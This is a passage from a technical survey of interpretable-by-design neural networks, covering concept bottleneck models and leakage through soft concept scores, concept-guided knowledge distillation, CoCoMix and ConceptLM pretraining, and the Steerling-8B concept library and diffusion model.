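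The joint bird model, the most accurate of the three, didn't benefit from corrections either. Its label predictor takes logits as input, and no particular logit means "yes", so the researchers had to substitute a typical high or low value from the training data. A version that used probabilities did improve with correction, but before correction it misidentified 22.4% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for the logit version.

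### Letting the network choose its concepts

Concept labels are expensive, and for many tasks nobody has a list of concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed a model that learns both the concepts and their weights:

f(x) = θ₁(x)·h₁(x) + θ₂(x)·h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)·hₖ(x)

Each h is a concept score, and each θ is that concept's weight for this input. A concept bottleneck with a linear label predictor uses the same weights for every input, whereas here a second network computes new weights for each input.

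This flexibility can make the explanation worthless. If there is only one concept, h(x) = x, then any function F can be written in this form by setting θ(x) = F(x)/x. The "weight" would then be the output of a black box in disguise. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a stability penalty:

L_θ = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ·∇h(x)‖

The first term is the rate at which the output changes with the input, and the second is the rate at which it would change if the weights stayed fixed. Suppose θ(x) = x, so f(x) = x². At x = 3, the explanation gives the concept a weight of 3, but the output rises at a rate of 6, so the penalty is 3. A constant weight would have no penalty. Training with this penalty favors weights that change little between similar inputs.

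The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder applied to the input. As with FLINT's attributes, people have to work out what each one means. One concept learned from handwritten digits seemed to respond to diagonal strokes, mostly in 7s.

The strongest penalty lowered accuracy on the digits from 99.11% to 98.7%, but a moderate penalty raised accuracy on some other data. The explanations were much more stable than those of LIME and SHAP, which can change visibly when someone adds noise too faint to affect the prediction. However, stable concepts don't necessarily match the ones people use. When Koh and colleagues trained a self-explaining network on the knee X-rays and probed it for the radiologists' concepts, the error was 0.676, almost the same as for an ordinary network.

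### How a concept score comes to carry extra information

Labeled concepts can also go wrong. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a model that has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Nearly all cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts are no help. But the scores are probabilities, and joint training can hide a signal in their exact values:

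| | Score for fur | Score for tail |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A label predictor that computes the logit for "cat" as 100 × (fur − tail) outputs +5 for cats and −5 for dogs, so it classifies both correctly with over 99% confidence.

This distortion lowers the total loss. If every score were 0.95, the concept loss would be 0.10 and the label loss 0.69, since the model could only guess the label. With the scores in the table, the concept loss rises to 0.16 but the label loss falls to less than 0.01. At λ = 1, the total drops from 0.80 to 0.16. A smaller λ reduces the penalty for the distortion, and Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for bird classification.

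A person reading the scores would see only that the animal probably has fur and a tail. Correcting a score can also make the prediction wrong. If someone confirms that a dog has fur by raising that score from 0.90 to 1, the logit becomes 100 × (1 − 0.95) = +5, and the model classifies the dog as a cat. In terms of the five conditions Madsen and colleagues set out, the concepts still determine the output exactly, but their names no longer describe them.

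*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) identified this leakage in jointly trained models and suggested training the concept predictor without the task labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that this doesn't fully prevent leakage. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a concept predictor to detect whether each remaining image was a 4 and whether it was a 5. The correct answer was always no, so these concepts could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network, given only the two predicted probabilities, classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

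A probability reflects how close an input is to the boundary between yes and no. For example, a 9 might look slightly more like a 4 than a 0 does, and 9 is odd while 0 is even. Two tiny probabilities can therefore carry a good deal of information about a digit's shape.

Leakage gets worse when an important concept is missing. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive. A model that knows only the signs of two numbers can reach an AUC of at most 0.875, because the third number decides the answer in half the cases. A jointly trained bottleneck with only those two concepts reached 0.999, so its scores must have contained information about the third.

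Mahinpei and colleagues then added an unlabeled unit to hold the missing concept. The unit didn't reliably learn it, and sometimes held information about the two named concepts instead. They also tried a method that removes correlations between concepts, but the leakage remained. Uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other in more complicated ways.

### Yes-or-no concepts and a side channel

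Havasi and colleagues block the signal by passing the label predictor only yes-or-no values ("hard" concepts) instead of probabilities ("soft" concepts). Since the concept predictor is often uncertain, the model draws 200 lists of yes-or-no values according to the concept predictor's probabilities and averages the resulting label predictions.

Hard concepts tend to lower accuracy, partly because standard models predict each concept separately. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales, and the model gives each a probability of 50%. Separate draws produce an animal with both a quarter of the time and one with neither another quarter. Havasi and colleagues' *autoregressive* predictor instead draws the concepts in order and takes the earlier ones into account, so once it has drawn "fur" it can rule out "scales". The table gives results on birds, in percent:

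| Model | Correct species | All 112 concepts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 75.4 | 47.7 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 82.7 | 47.9 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 82.1 | 0.1 |
| Hard | 79.5 | 68.0 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.7 | 81.4 |

The autoregressive model came within a point of the best soft model. When the researchers corrected the models' concepts, it improved steadily, while the sequential and joint soft models got worse. The autoregressive model also took far more computation. On birds, it needed 200 passes through the data instead of 60, and each pass took about 60% longer.

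The two figures in the last row are nearly equal, which is also what one would expect if the model recognized the species and looked up its concepts without checking any of them. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a model can do this because every photograph of a species has the same 112 concept values. Koh and colleagues assigned these values by majority vote to reduce errors in the bird labels, and Havasi and colleagues did the same. Hard concepts stop the model from passing extra information through the decimals of the concept values, but they don't ensure that it uses the right evidence for each concept.

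When the list of concepts is incomplete, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of 20 to 100 unnamed yes-or-no variables. In tests where they withheld some concepts, this restored accuracy to about the level of the soft model. They also measure how complete the named concepts are:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

I is mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one thing by knowing another. C is 1 if the concepts contain all the information in the input that is relevant to the answer, and 0 if they contain none of it.

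Koh and colleagues warned that a side channel might duplicate a named concept, so correcting that concept would have little effect. Havasi and colleagues found that corrections still worked well, and their users can predict without the side channel when they need a full explanation. But *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that models without a side channel can be much less accurate, and *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) says that in models with one, it is hard to keep the extra information separate from the concepts.

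### Concept vectors and borrowed labels

Concept embedding models represent each concept as a vector of numbers. The vector for "red wing" can then include the shade and pattern of the red, nuances that Gao and colleagues say a single score would lose. The model still outputs a score for each concept, but the label predictor uses the vectors.

To test how much of the prediction the scores account for, Saralajew and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the species from the scores alone. It got 69.7% right, compared with 76.9% for the full model. The gap grew when the models trained on separate labels for each photograph, with the classifier at 52.2% and the full model at 67.5%. A classifier that used the vectors came close to the full model in both cases, so the information missing from the scores was in the vectors.

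They also blurred the part of the bird that a concept referred to. The concept's score, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 on average, barely more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, which would have been hard to explain from the scores.

Label-free bottlenecks avoid the cost of human labels by having another model score the concepts. For images this is often CLIP, which rates how well a phrase matches a picture. The ratings are continuous, so they can leak in the same way as other soft scores. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) scrambled the ratings. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing, but the label-free model did much better because its last layer could still get the class from the exact values. Saralajew and colleagues also cite a study by Jeon and others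 in which label-free concept scores kept 87–90% of their value after the researchers deleted the relevant part of the image.

### A bottleneck in a language model

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) extends the use of borrowed labels and a side channel to text. One version of its system, CB-LLM, classifies text and another writes it.

For classification, ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. A smaller model scores how closely each text matches each concept. The researchers then set a score to zero if the concept belongs to a different class from the text, train a concept layer to reproduce the resulting scores, and add a linear layer that picks the class. On four data sets, accuracy was within 0.6 points of an ordinary fine-tuned model's, and slightly higher on two of them. Without the step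 that sets scores to zero, accuracy was 1 to 5 points lower than the ordinary model's.

That step corrects some mistakes, but it also makes the concept labels depend on the answer. If a customer loves the food but complains about the price, the review counts as positive, so its target for "overpriced" is zero. The unit therefore learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review", which may explain part of the accuracy gain.

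People rated the match between concepts and texts 4.12 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.75 for an earlier approach. When Sun and colleagues switched off the concept "overpriced", the classification of 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. Another language model classified 79% of these reviews as describing something as overpriced.

The version that writes text needs a side channel, because no short list of concepts can determine the next word. Sun and colleagues put a layer of unnamed units next to the concept layer in Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model. The risk is that the model will rely entirely on the unnamed units instead of the concepts.

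They counter this with *adversarial training*, in which two parts of a system train against each other. A linear classifier tries to identify the concept from the unnamed units, while those units train to make its answer as uncertain as possible. With four news topics, the ideal result is a classifier that gives each topic 25%. The loss for the unnamed units is

L_e = Σ pₖ·log pₖ

where pₖ is the probability the classifier gives to concept k. This is zero when the classifier is certain and reaches its minimum, −1.39 for four topics, when all the probabilities are equal. The classifier is only needed during training.

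To test the result, the researchers set one concept to a high value, let the model write, and checked whether the text matched. They also measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a reference model finds the text more predictable:

| Data set | Classes | Steering worked, no adversary | Steering worked, with adversary | Perplexity, ordinary model | Perplexity, CB-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 57% | 82% | 84.7 | 116.2 |
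| Yelp (business reviews) | 2 | 69% | 95% | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| AG News | 4 | 52% | 85% | 12.5 | 18.3 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 21% | 76% | 41.5 | 37.6 |

Adversarial training made the concepts much more effective. Perplexity nearly doubled on Yelp, but Sun and colleagues consider the differences in perplexity unimportant because garbled text can score around 500. A chatbot with separate units for harmful requests and harmful replies detected harmful requests 99.96% of the time, and steering its replies worked 91% of the time.

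The adversary is linear, so the unnamed units could still hold concept information in a form it can't detect. The concepts were only the data sets' own classes, at most 14 of them, whereas Steerling-8B has more than 33,000 concepts.

### Recent measurements of leakage and lost accuracy

A common measure of leakage compares what a predicted concept reveals about the answer with what the true concept reveals:

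CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone knows the concept. In the cat and dog example, the true value of "fur" gives no information about the answer, while the leaky score determines it, so the leakage is 1, the maximum.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.108 for a probabilistic version, each from a single training run. A fourth design scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low score can therefore mean that the model doesn't use its concepts to make the prediction.

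Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, compared three soft and three hard bottlenecks with an ordinary network. The hard ones had almost no leakage, and the soft ones leaked on every data set. The table shows their accuracy in percent:

| Data set | Ordinary network | Soft bottlenecks | Hard bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 73 | 70–74 | 72–73 |
| PartImageNet | 77 | 71–75 | 9–10 |
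| Pascal-Part | 89 | 80–83 | 52–70 |

PartImageNet has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, such as parts of an animal or a vehicle. Even a classifier given the true concepts got only about 12% right. The soft models got more than 70% right while predicting 98–99% of the concepts correctly. Most of their accuracy must have come from information in the scores that the concepts don't contain. The usual measures, accuracy on the task and accuracy on the concepts, would not have revealed this.

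The audit by Saralajew and colleagues also casts doubt on the result that hard models seem to lose nothing on birds. All photographs of a species share the same labels, which match what people marked in individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Mismatches often occur because the labeled part isn't visible. A model that relied on visible evidence would therefore score about 82% on these labels. The model in Koh and colleagues' experiment scored 97%, which suggests that it was inferring concepts from the species. Alshami and colleagues found something similar with artificial pictures in which one attribute of a bird had been swapped for another. The models recognized the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, which was worse than chance.

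Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the attributes people had marked in each photograph. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, about half as many as typical bottlenecks do. This isn't a strict upper limit, because only one person annotated each photograph and an image can contain finer detail than a yes-or-no label can record.

To find out where the rest of the accuracy came from, they restricted each concept score to a small patch of the image. A linear classifier's accuracy using the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Joint training raised it to 55%, but the share of correct concepts fell from 90% to 71%.

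Saralajew and colleagues agree with Espinosa Zarlenga that some of this extra information, or leakage, may be necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, but they want researchers to identify its source before crediting the concepts with the model's accuracy.

Even the restricted scores were often based on the wrong patch. For concepts about the head, the strongest response was near the head 80% of the time, but for concepts about the body, it was near the body only 18% of the time. The head is the best clue to the species, and the species determines all the labels. Training on separate labels for each photograph raised the figure for the body to 46%, but a classifier using those scores then identified only 25% of the birds.

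## Can what is found in one network guide the training of another?

The labels for a concept layer usually come from people, or from a model such as CLIP that scores concepts. They could also come from inside a trained network. Researchers first explain a teacher network, then train a student to match both the teacher's answers and the explanation. The explanation may be a map of the image regions that mattered, a circuit researchers have already worked out, or a list of features from a sparse autoencoder.

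### The same answer for a different reason

Alharbi, Vu and Thai (2021), in *Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation*, used SHAP to make heat maps of the image areas that raised or lowered the score of the predicted class. They found that a distilled student's map could differ from its teacher's for the same image. Their method, XDistillation, trains an autoencoder to approximate the teacher's map from the image and gives the result to the student as an extra input. However, the autoencoder is a separate part of the system, so its map doesn't describe how the student classifies the image.

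Sometimes a student's answers on the training data don't show whether it uses the same features as its teacher. In Waterbirds-100, a set of bird photographs, every land bird in the training set appears on land and every water bird over water. A student that uses the background can therefore match a teacher that uses the bird throughout training, but the two would disagree on a photograph of a land bird over water.

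### Adding the heat map to the loss

Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, introduced explanation-enhanced distillation, or e²KD, which adds a comparison of heat maps to the ordinary distillation loss:

L = L_KD + λ·[1 − cos(E_T, E_S)]

E_T and E_S are the teacher's and the student's maps for the class that the teacher predicts. For standard networks, the maps come from GradCAM, a post-hoc method that uses gradients to estimate how much each position in the last convolutional layer raises the score of the class. Each position corresponds to an area of the image. For B-cos networks, the maps come from the network's own computation.

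Suppose a map has only two areas, the bird and the background. The teacher's map is (1, 0) and the student's is (0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity is 0.6, so the added term is 0.4·λ, even if the two models give identical probabilities. Training then pushes the student to rely more on the bird.

The teacher and student can have different architectures because the loss uses only outputs and maps. Researchers can compute the maps once, before training, and crop or flip each map along with its image. This saves computation but makes the maps less exact. In one experiment with 50 images per class, precomputed maps raised accuracy from 33.4% to 38.7%, while maps computed during training raised it from 37.3% to 45.4%.

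### Three tests of a faithful student

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues argue that a faithful student network should match its teacher's predictions on individual inputs, rely on the same parts of those inputs, and keep the useful properties of the teacher's explanations.

They tested agreement on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The teacher was 73.3% accurate. The table gives results for a smaller student, in percent:

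| Training images per class | No teacher: accuracy | Ordinary distillation: accuracy | Ordinary distillation: agreement | e²KD: accuracy | e²KD: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.3 | 49.8 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 61.7 |
| 200 | 47.0 | 63.1 | 71.9 | 64.1 | 73.2 |
| All | 69.8 | 71.8 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 81.6 |

The maps helped most when there were few training images, since each map gives the student information that the probabilities leave out. With all the data, the maps made almost no difference, and the student still disagreed with its teacher on 18.4% of the test images. The maps also helped when the training images had little to do with the task. A B-cos student that learned the ImageNet classes only from a teacher's responses to photographs of scenes got 14.9% right without maps and 19.8% with them.

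The second test used Waterbirds-100 and a teacher that earlier researchers had trained to rely on the bird. On test images with the backgrounds swapped, four kinds of student got 20.5–27.5% right after ordinary distillation and 32.2–37.8% after e²KD. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of maps, because the method trains on the maps directly but never on swapped backgrounds. But guessing between the two classes would get 50% right, so even the e²KD students must have followed the background more often than the bird. The teacher got only 61.2% right on such images, which limits what a student could learn from it.

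In the third test, the teacher had learned to keep its maps inside boxes people had drawn around objects. On average, 75.7% of the teacher's map fell inside the box, compared with 60.1% for an ordinary student and 71.1% for an e²KD student. That improvement is expected because the loss rewards it, but the student's F1 score also rose, from 60.1 to 67.6, and the map term doesn't directly reward F1.

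A heat map shows which part of an image a network relies on, but not which feature of that part it uses. If a teacher network recognizes a gull by the shape of its beak and a student network recognizes it by the beak's color, their heat maps could be identical.

### A teacher with separate parts

Chowdhury, Liang and colleagues object in *Harnessing Teacher's Explanation for Improved Knowledge Distillation* that standard attribution methods explain one example at a time. The same feature value can get a different score in another example, so the student has no consistent rule to learn. Their variant, Knowledge Explaining Distillation (KED), uses a teacher whose structure provides the explanation. The teacher divides the input features into groups, and a separate small network computes class probabilities from each group. If the classes are equally common, the teacher multiplies each class's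 probabilities across the groups and rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose one group gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 20%, and another gives them 60% and 40%. The products are 0.48 and 0.08, so the teacher gives "cat" 86%.

The student has the same structure and learns to match both the final probabilities and those from each group. On CIFAR-100, one student reached 70.4% accuracy with either ordinary distillation or e²KD, and 73.5% with KED. Part of the gain may come from the divided structure, which the other students lacked. For images, the groups consist of unnamed internal features, so a person can see, for example, that the third group favored "cat", but not what that group detects.

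### Copying a known circuit

Heat maps compare how inputs affect outputs, but two networks can also differ in the steps between. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared how GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and DistilGPT2, a student two-thirds its size, continue a series of numbers embedded in sentences. They removed parts of each model one at a time and kept those whose removal cut the model's preference for the right answer by at least 20%.

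The student had merged some of the teacher's functions, dropped others, and relied more heavily on fewer parts. For example, the teacher had an *attention head* (a part that moves information between words) that tracked earlier numbers in the series, and the student had no equivalent. Haskins and Adams found similar changes in two other pairs of models. An explanation of the teacher's circuit would therefore be partly wrong for the student.

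Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, trained students to copy a circuit. Their teacher was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. One task was to track which object is in which box, and the other was to work out what a character in a story believes. Earlier research had identified the attention heads that matter for such tasks. The loss is

L = L_task + λ·Σ [1 − CKA(student head, teacher head)]

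L_task trains the student on the teacher's answers. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two heads, even if they produce lists of numbers of different lengths. For a batch of prompts, it measures how similar the student head's outputs are for each pair of prompts, does the same for the teacher's head, and compares the two sets of similarities. CKA is 1 if the two sets follow the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated.

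To decide which heads to compare, Wadhwa and colleagues removed them one at a time. They paired each student head with the teacher head whose removal left the two models about equally accurate. This is a rough guide, because heads that do different jobs can matter equally. The table shows accuracy for a student with 3 billion parameters, in percent:

| Training | Tracking objects | Tracking beliefs |
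|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 58 |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 78 | 63 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 77 | 62 |
| Same, with randomly paired heads | 63 | 49 |
| Same, with whole layers compared | 79 | 63 |
| Same, with matched heads | 82 | 65 |
| Teacher | 85 | 76 |

Matching heads worked best, and random pairing did worse than no training, so the choice of pairs clearly matters.

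They also checked whether the mechanism itself had transferred to a student with 1 billion parameters. In the teacher, certain heads focus on the object in the box that the question asks about. The matching student heads originally gave that object 37% of their attention, which rose to 44% after training on answers alone and to 56% after circuit distillation. The loss doesn't reward attention to any particular word, so this increase is better evidence of transfer than a rise in CKA would be. The rank correlation between the importance of the student's heads and the teacher's also rose from 0.18 to 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match.

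Circuit distillation can transfer an existing explanation from a teacher model to a student, but someone must first have found a circuit in the teacher. It also needs access to the teacher's weights and a student that can already do the task a little.

### Concepts from a smaller model

In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (2025), Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta developed CoCoMix, which uses features from GPT-2 to train new language models from scratch, most of them larger than GPT-2. An existing sparse autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer finds these features automatically. It has 32,768 features and keeps 32 active at a time.

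Many active features have little to do with the next word. Tack and colleagues therefore run the rest of GPT-2 from the autoencoder's reconstruction and give each feature an attribution score:

a = c ⊙ ∇_c [−log p(next word)]

Here c is the list of feature values before the autoencoder discards the small ones, ∇_c is the gradient of the loss with respect to each feature, and ⊙ multiplies each value by its own gradient. Suppose a "website address" feature has a value of 3 and a gradient of −0.2. The product is −0.6, so removing the feature would raise the loss by roughly 0.6. A "sports" feature with a value of 5 and a gradient of −0.01 is more active, but removing it would raise the loss by only roughly 0.05.

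The four features with the highest scores become the training targets. Under the printed formula, features that help predict the next word get negative scores, so the actual procedure presumably reverses the sign. The score is also only a linear estimate, so it has the usual weaknesses of gradient-based explanations.

The new model learns to predict the four targets from its own hidden state h. A linear layer computes a logit for every feature, z = Mh, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities q. The concept loss is

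L_concept = −¼·(log q₁ + log q₂ + log q₃ + log q₄)

where q₁ to q₄ are the probabilities of the targets. The model then keeps only its largest logits and compresses them into one vector:

ĉ = W·TopK(z) + b

This vector, the "continuous concept", is as long as a hidden state. The model inserts one after each hidden state, so the later layers receive the sequence h₁, ĉ₁, h₂, ĉ₂ and so on. The full loss at each position is

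L = −log p(next word | all h and ĉ so far) + 0.1·L_concept

After training, the new model predicts the concepts by itself and no longer needs GPT-2 or the autoencoder.

### What CoCoMix gains and costs

Tack and colleagues compared CoCoMix with ordinary training and ordinary distillation from GPT-2. Each model in the table trained on 20 billion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The figures are perplexity on real text, where lower is better. The average covers web text and two other test sets.

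| Parameters | Web text: ordinary | Web text: distilled | Web text: CoCoMix | Average: ordinary | Average: distilled | Average: CoCoMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 25.3 | 25.2 | 24.7 | 61.8 | 58.5 | 58.2 |
| 386 million | 16.3 | 16.4 | 15.9 | 24.2 | 23.4 | 21.4 |
| 1.38 billion | 14.3 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 18.6 | 18.5 | 18.1 |

CoCoMix did best at every size, but on web text its perplexity was only 2–3% lower than with ordinary training. The large drop in the middle row comes mostly from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where perplexity fell from 26.3 to 19.3. At 1.38 billion parameters, average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and common sense was 48.7% with ordinary training, 49.1% with distillation and 49.7% with CoCoMix.

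In a longer run, the largest ordinary model trained on 200 billion tokens. CoCoMix reached the same perplexity on web text with 21.5% fewer tokens.

CoCoMix saves data but needs more computation for each token. Tack and colleagues acknowledge this but don't give a figure, though it can be roughly estimated from the design. The largest model has 24 layers and inserts the concepts after the sixth, so the other 18 layers process twice as many vectors. Each token therefore takes 6 + 2 × 18 = 42 layer computations instead of 24, or 75% more. The ordinary model was slightly wider, which narrows the gap a little. Even with 21.5% fewer tokens, CoCoMix would need roughly a third more computation in total, plus the computation needed to get the targets from GPT-2. The method therefore makes most sense when text is scarcer than computing power.

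The extra computation might also explain the better predictions. To test this, the researchers inserted learned filler vectors, called pause tokens, in the same places. CoCoMix still did better, so the content of the inserted vectors matters. In other experiments with the smallest model, predicting the concepts without inserting them helped only a little, and inserting vectors without the concept loss had little effect. Choosing the target concepts by attribution instead of activity improved data efficiency by 17.5%.

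With CoCoMix, a model can learn from one a tenth of its size. It copies only a few features per token, and can learn to ignore those that don't help. In the 386-million-parameter model, 5.8% of the features had almost no weight in the inserted vector. Ordinary distillation trains the student to copy the teacher's predictions, including its mistakes, and distilled students fell behind students trained without it once they had outgrown the teacher. This was clearest when they trained on mathematical text, which differed from GPT-2's training data.

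### Can people read and use the inserted concepts?

Each predicted concept shares its index with a feature in GPT-2's autoencoder, so a label for the feature should also apply in the new model. Tack and colleagues tested this by changing one concept's logit and letting the model generate text. With the prompt "The best platform for buying tickets is the", raising a concept labeled "site address" led the model to mention Ticketmaster.com. Raising a "dollar" concept produced a ticket price of $25, and raising a "phone" concept produced a recommendation to use an iPhone. The same features had similar effects in GPT-2.

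The paper shows eight such examples with six concepts, and not all of them work. With the prompt "Latent concept modeling is a", the "phone" concept produced a passage about databases, while GPT-2 wrote about an Android device. An "aggressive tone" concept produced "I'm not sure what is going on here". Unlike Sun and colleagues, who did so for CB-LLM, the researchers don't report how often steering works across many prompts and concepts. They also don't report how often the model predicts the right features.

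The quality of the labels depends on the autoencoder, whose features can change when researchers retrain it. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) used a score like CoCoMix's to select the features that mattered most, retrained the autoencoder around them, and repeated this seven times. Out of about 65,000 features, they found a core of 197 that kept being selected. CoCoMix instead takes its targets from the full set of features in a single autoencoder.

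Even with perfect labels, the concepts would explain only part of a prediction. The ordinary hidden states continue through the later layers beside the concepts, as a side channel. The concept scores could also carry information beyond their labels, as in a jointly trained bottleneck, because the next-word loss helps shape them. Under the conditions set out by Madsen and colleagues, the concepts take part in the computation, but nobody has measured how much of the output they account for. The later layers also combine the concepts with everything else in complicated ways, so the effect of changing a concept's score can't be predicted from the score itself.

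### Better training without readable concepts

In later work, a sparse autoencoder helps train a model but doesn't make the finished model readable. In *Resa*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) train the autoencoder on a small reasoning model's hidden states, freeze it and insert it into a target model of the same architecture and size. They then train small additions to the target's weights until its outputs are nearly the same with and without the autoencoder. Finally, they remove the autoencoder, which leaves the model with no readable layer. The procedure cost about $1 and, for some models, kept over 97% of the reasoning performance of versions trained by reinforcement learning, a much more expensive method. In some of the main experiments, the source and the target were the same model, so the features didn't have to come from a better one.

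In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) train a model called ConceptLM without a teacher or an autoencoder. ConceptLM averages the hidden states of each group of four tokens and learns to predict the next group's average by combining entries from a learned set of codes. It adds this prediction to the hidden states it uses to predict the next tokens. In their main comparison, ConceptLM matched the largest ordinary model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, with 76% of the tokens and 81% of the computation.

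ConceptLM's training runs were much shorter than Meta's runs for CoCoMix, so the two savings aren't directly comparable. But ConceptLM's codes have no names, and its loss doesn't favor codes that a person would recognize. A model can therefore learn from less text by predicting its own abstract summaries, so CoCoMix's 21.5% saving isn't evidence that its concepts are meaningful to people.

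## Can a language model be pretrained to predict through named concepts?

Steerling-8B learns named concepts while it learns language, whereas CoCoMix takes its concepts from a model that has already been trained, and ConceptLM learns unnamed codes. Guide Labs trained the 8-billion-parameter model Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens of text, much of it labeled using a set of about 33,000 concepts, and released it in February 2026.

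It appears to be the largest test of this idea so far. CB-LLM was about the same size, but it added its few concepts to a model that had already been trained. Other recent papers use "concept" in a different sense. *Conceptizer* (2026) describes a loss that trains existing language models to predict groups of related words. Some of these groups result from spelling alone. In Llama, "care" belongs to 45 groups, 12 of them only because longer words such as "careening" and "careworn" begin with the same token. The model in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) learns its concepts by compressing its own hidden states, much as ConceptLM does, so they don't start with names. *From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) points out that no shared benchmark compares such designs.

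### How tags became concepts

Madsen and colleagues needed a huge amount of text labeled with concepts, and no existing list was broad enough. They built their own list, Atlas, from 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code.

They split the documents into 44 million passages, most around 150 tokens long. Mistral Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, wrote 10 to 15 tags for each passage, covering its topic, purpose and tone. For a passage about cartoon characters going fishing, the tags included "anime", "storytelling", "lighthearted" and "fishing-techniques". This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were unique.

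Many tags meant nearly the same thing, so the researchers turned each tag into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters. "Missing pet" and "missing dog", for example, ended up together. Mistral Small rated how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and the researchers discarded about 17,000 with low ratings. The model then wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. Another 126 labels, mostly for tone and for references to demographic groups, brought the total to 33,732.

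A much smaller model then learned from 2.3 million of the tagged passages to assign these labels, and it labeled all 11 billion passages in the training text. Its examples listed only the concepts that were present, so a missing label could mean that the concept was absent or just that Mistral Small had left it out.

Mistral Small also graded the labels from 1 to 5, where 2 means the passage barely touches on the concept and 3 means the concept is moderately present. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts made from them 3.50, and the small model's labels 2.94. Steerling-8B learned from the small model's labels, so much of its training data linked passages to concepts that were only moderately or weakly present. People who graded small samples of the tags and concepts gave scores about 0.4 higher, so Mistral Small's grades may be slightly low.

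### The human study

The same language model wrote the tags, named the clusters and graded the results, so it could have given fluent names to meaningless clusters. To check this with people, Madsen and colleagues chose 100 concepts and listed the words most closely tied to each one, measured by *lift*:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If "oven" makes up 0.2% of the words in passages labeled "baking" and 0.01% of all words, its lift for "baking" is 20.

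Nine people who saw only the word lists suggested a name for each and rated whether its words formed a recognizable concept. They judged the list recognizable in 55% of responses, borderline in 27%, and incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated how well different names fit the lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers picked them.

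So when the words do form a concept, the Atlas name usually fits. But 34 concepts are only about 0.1% of the library, and Madsen and colleagues say the study supports their naming method without certifying each concept. The study also tested only the labeled text, so it provides no evidence about whether Steerling-8B's internal variables match the same names.

### A model that fills in blanks

Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time. Steerling-8B is a *diffusion* language model, which learns by restoring damaged text. Training replaces a random share of the tokens with a mask symbol, and the model predicts the originals:

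L = average of −log p(original token | masked text), over the masked positions

The model writes text one block at a time, starting each block as 64 masks. It fills in the position where it is most confident and repeats this until the block is full. Within a block, each token can depend on the tokens on both sides of it. No block depends on later blocks, so the model can reuse its computation for earlier blocks when it writes a new one.

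Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because so much practice with masks makes masking a word in the prompt a fair test of how much that word mattered. To score a word, they average the gradient of the logit along a straight path from the mask's embedding to the word's embedding, and multiply by the difference between the two:

score = (T_word − T_mask) · (average gradient along the path)

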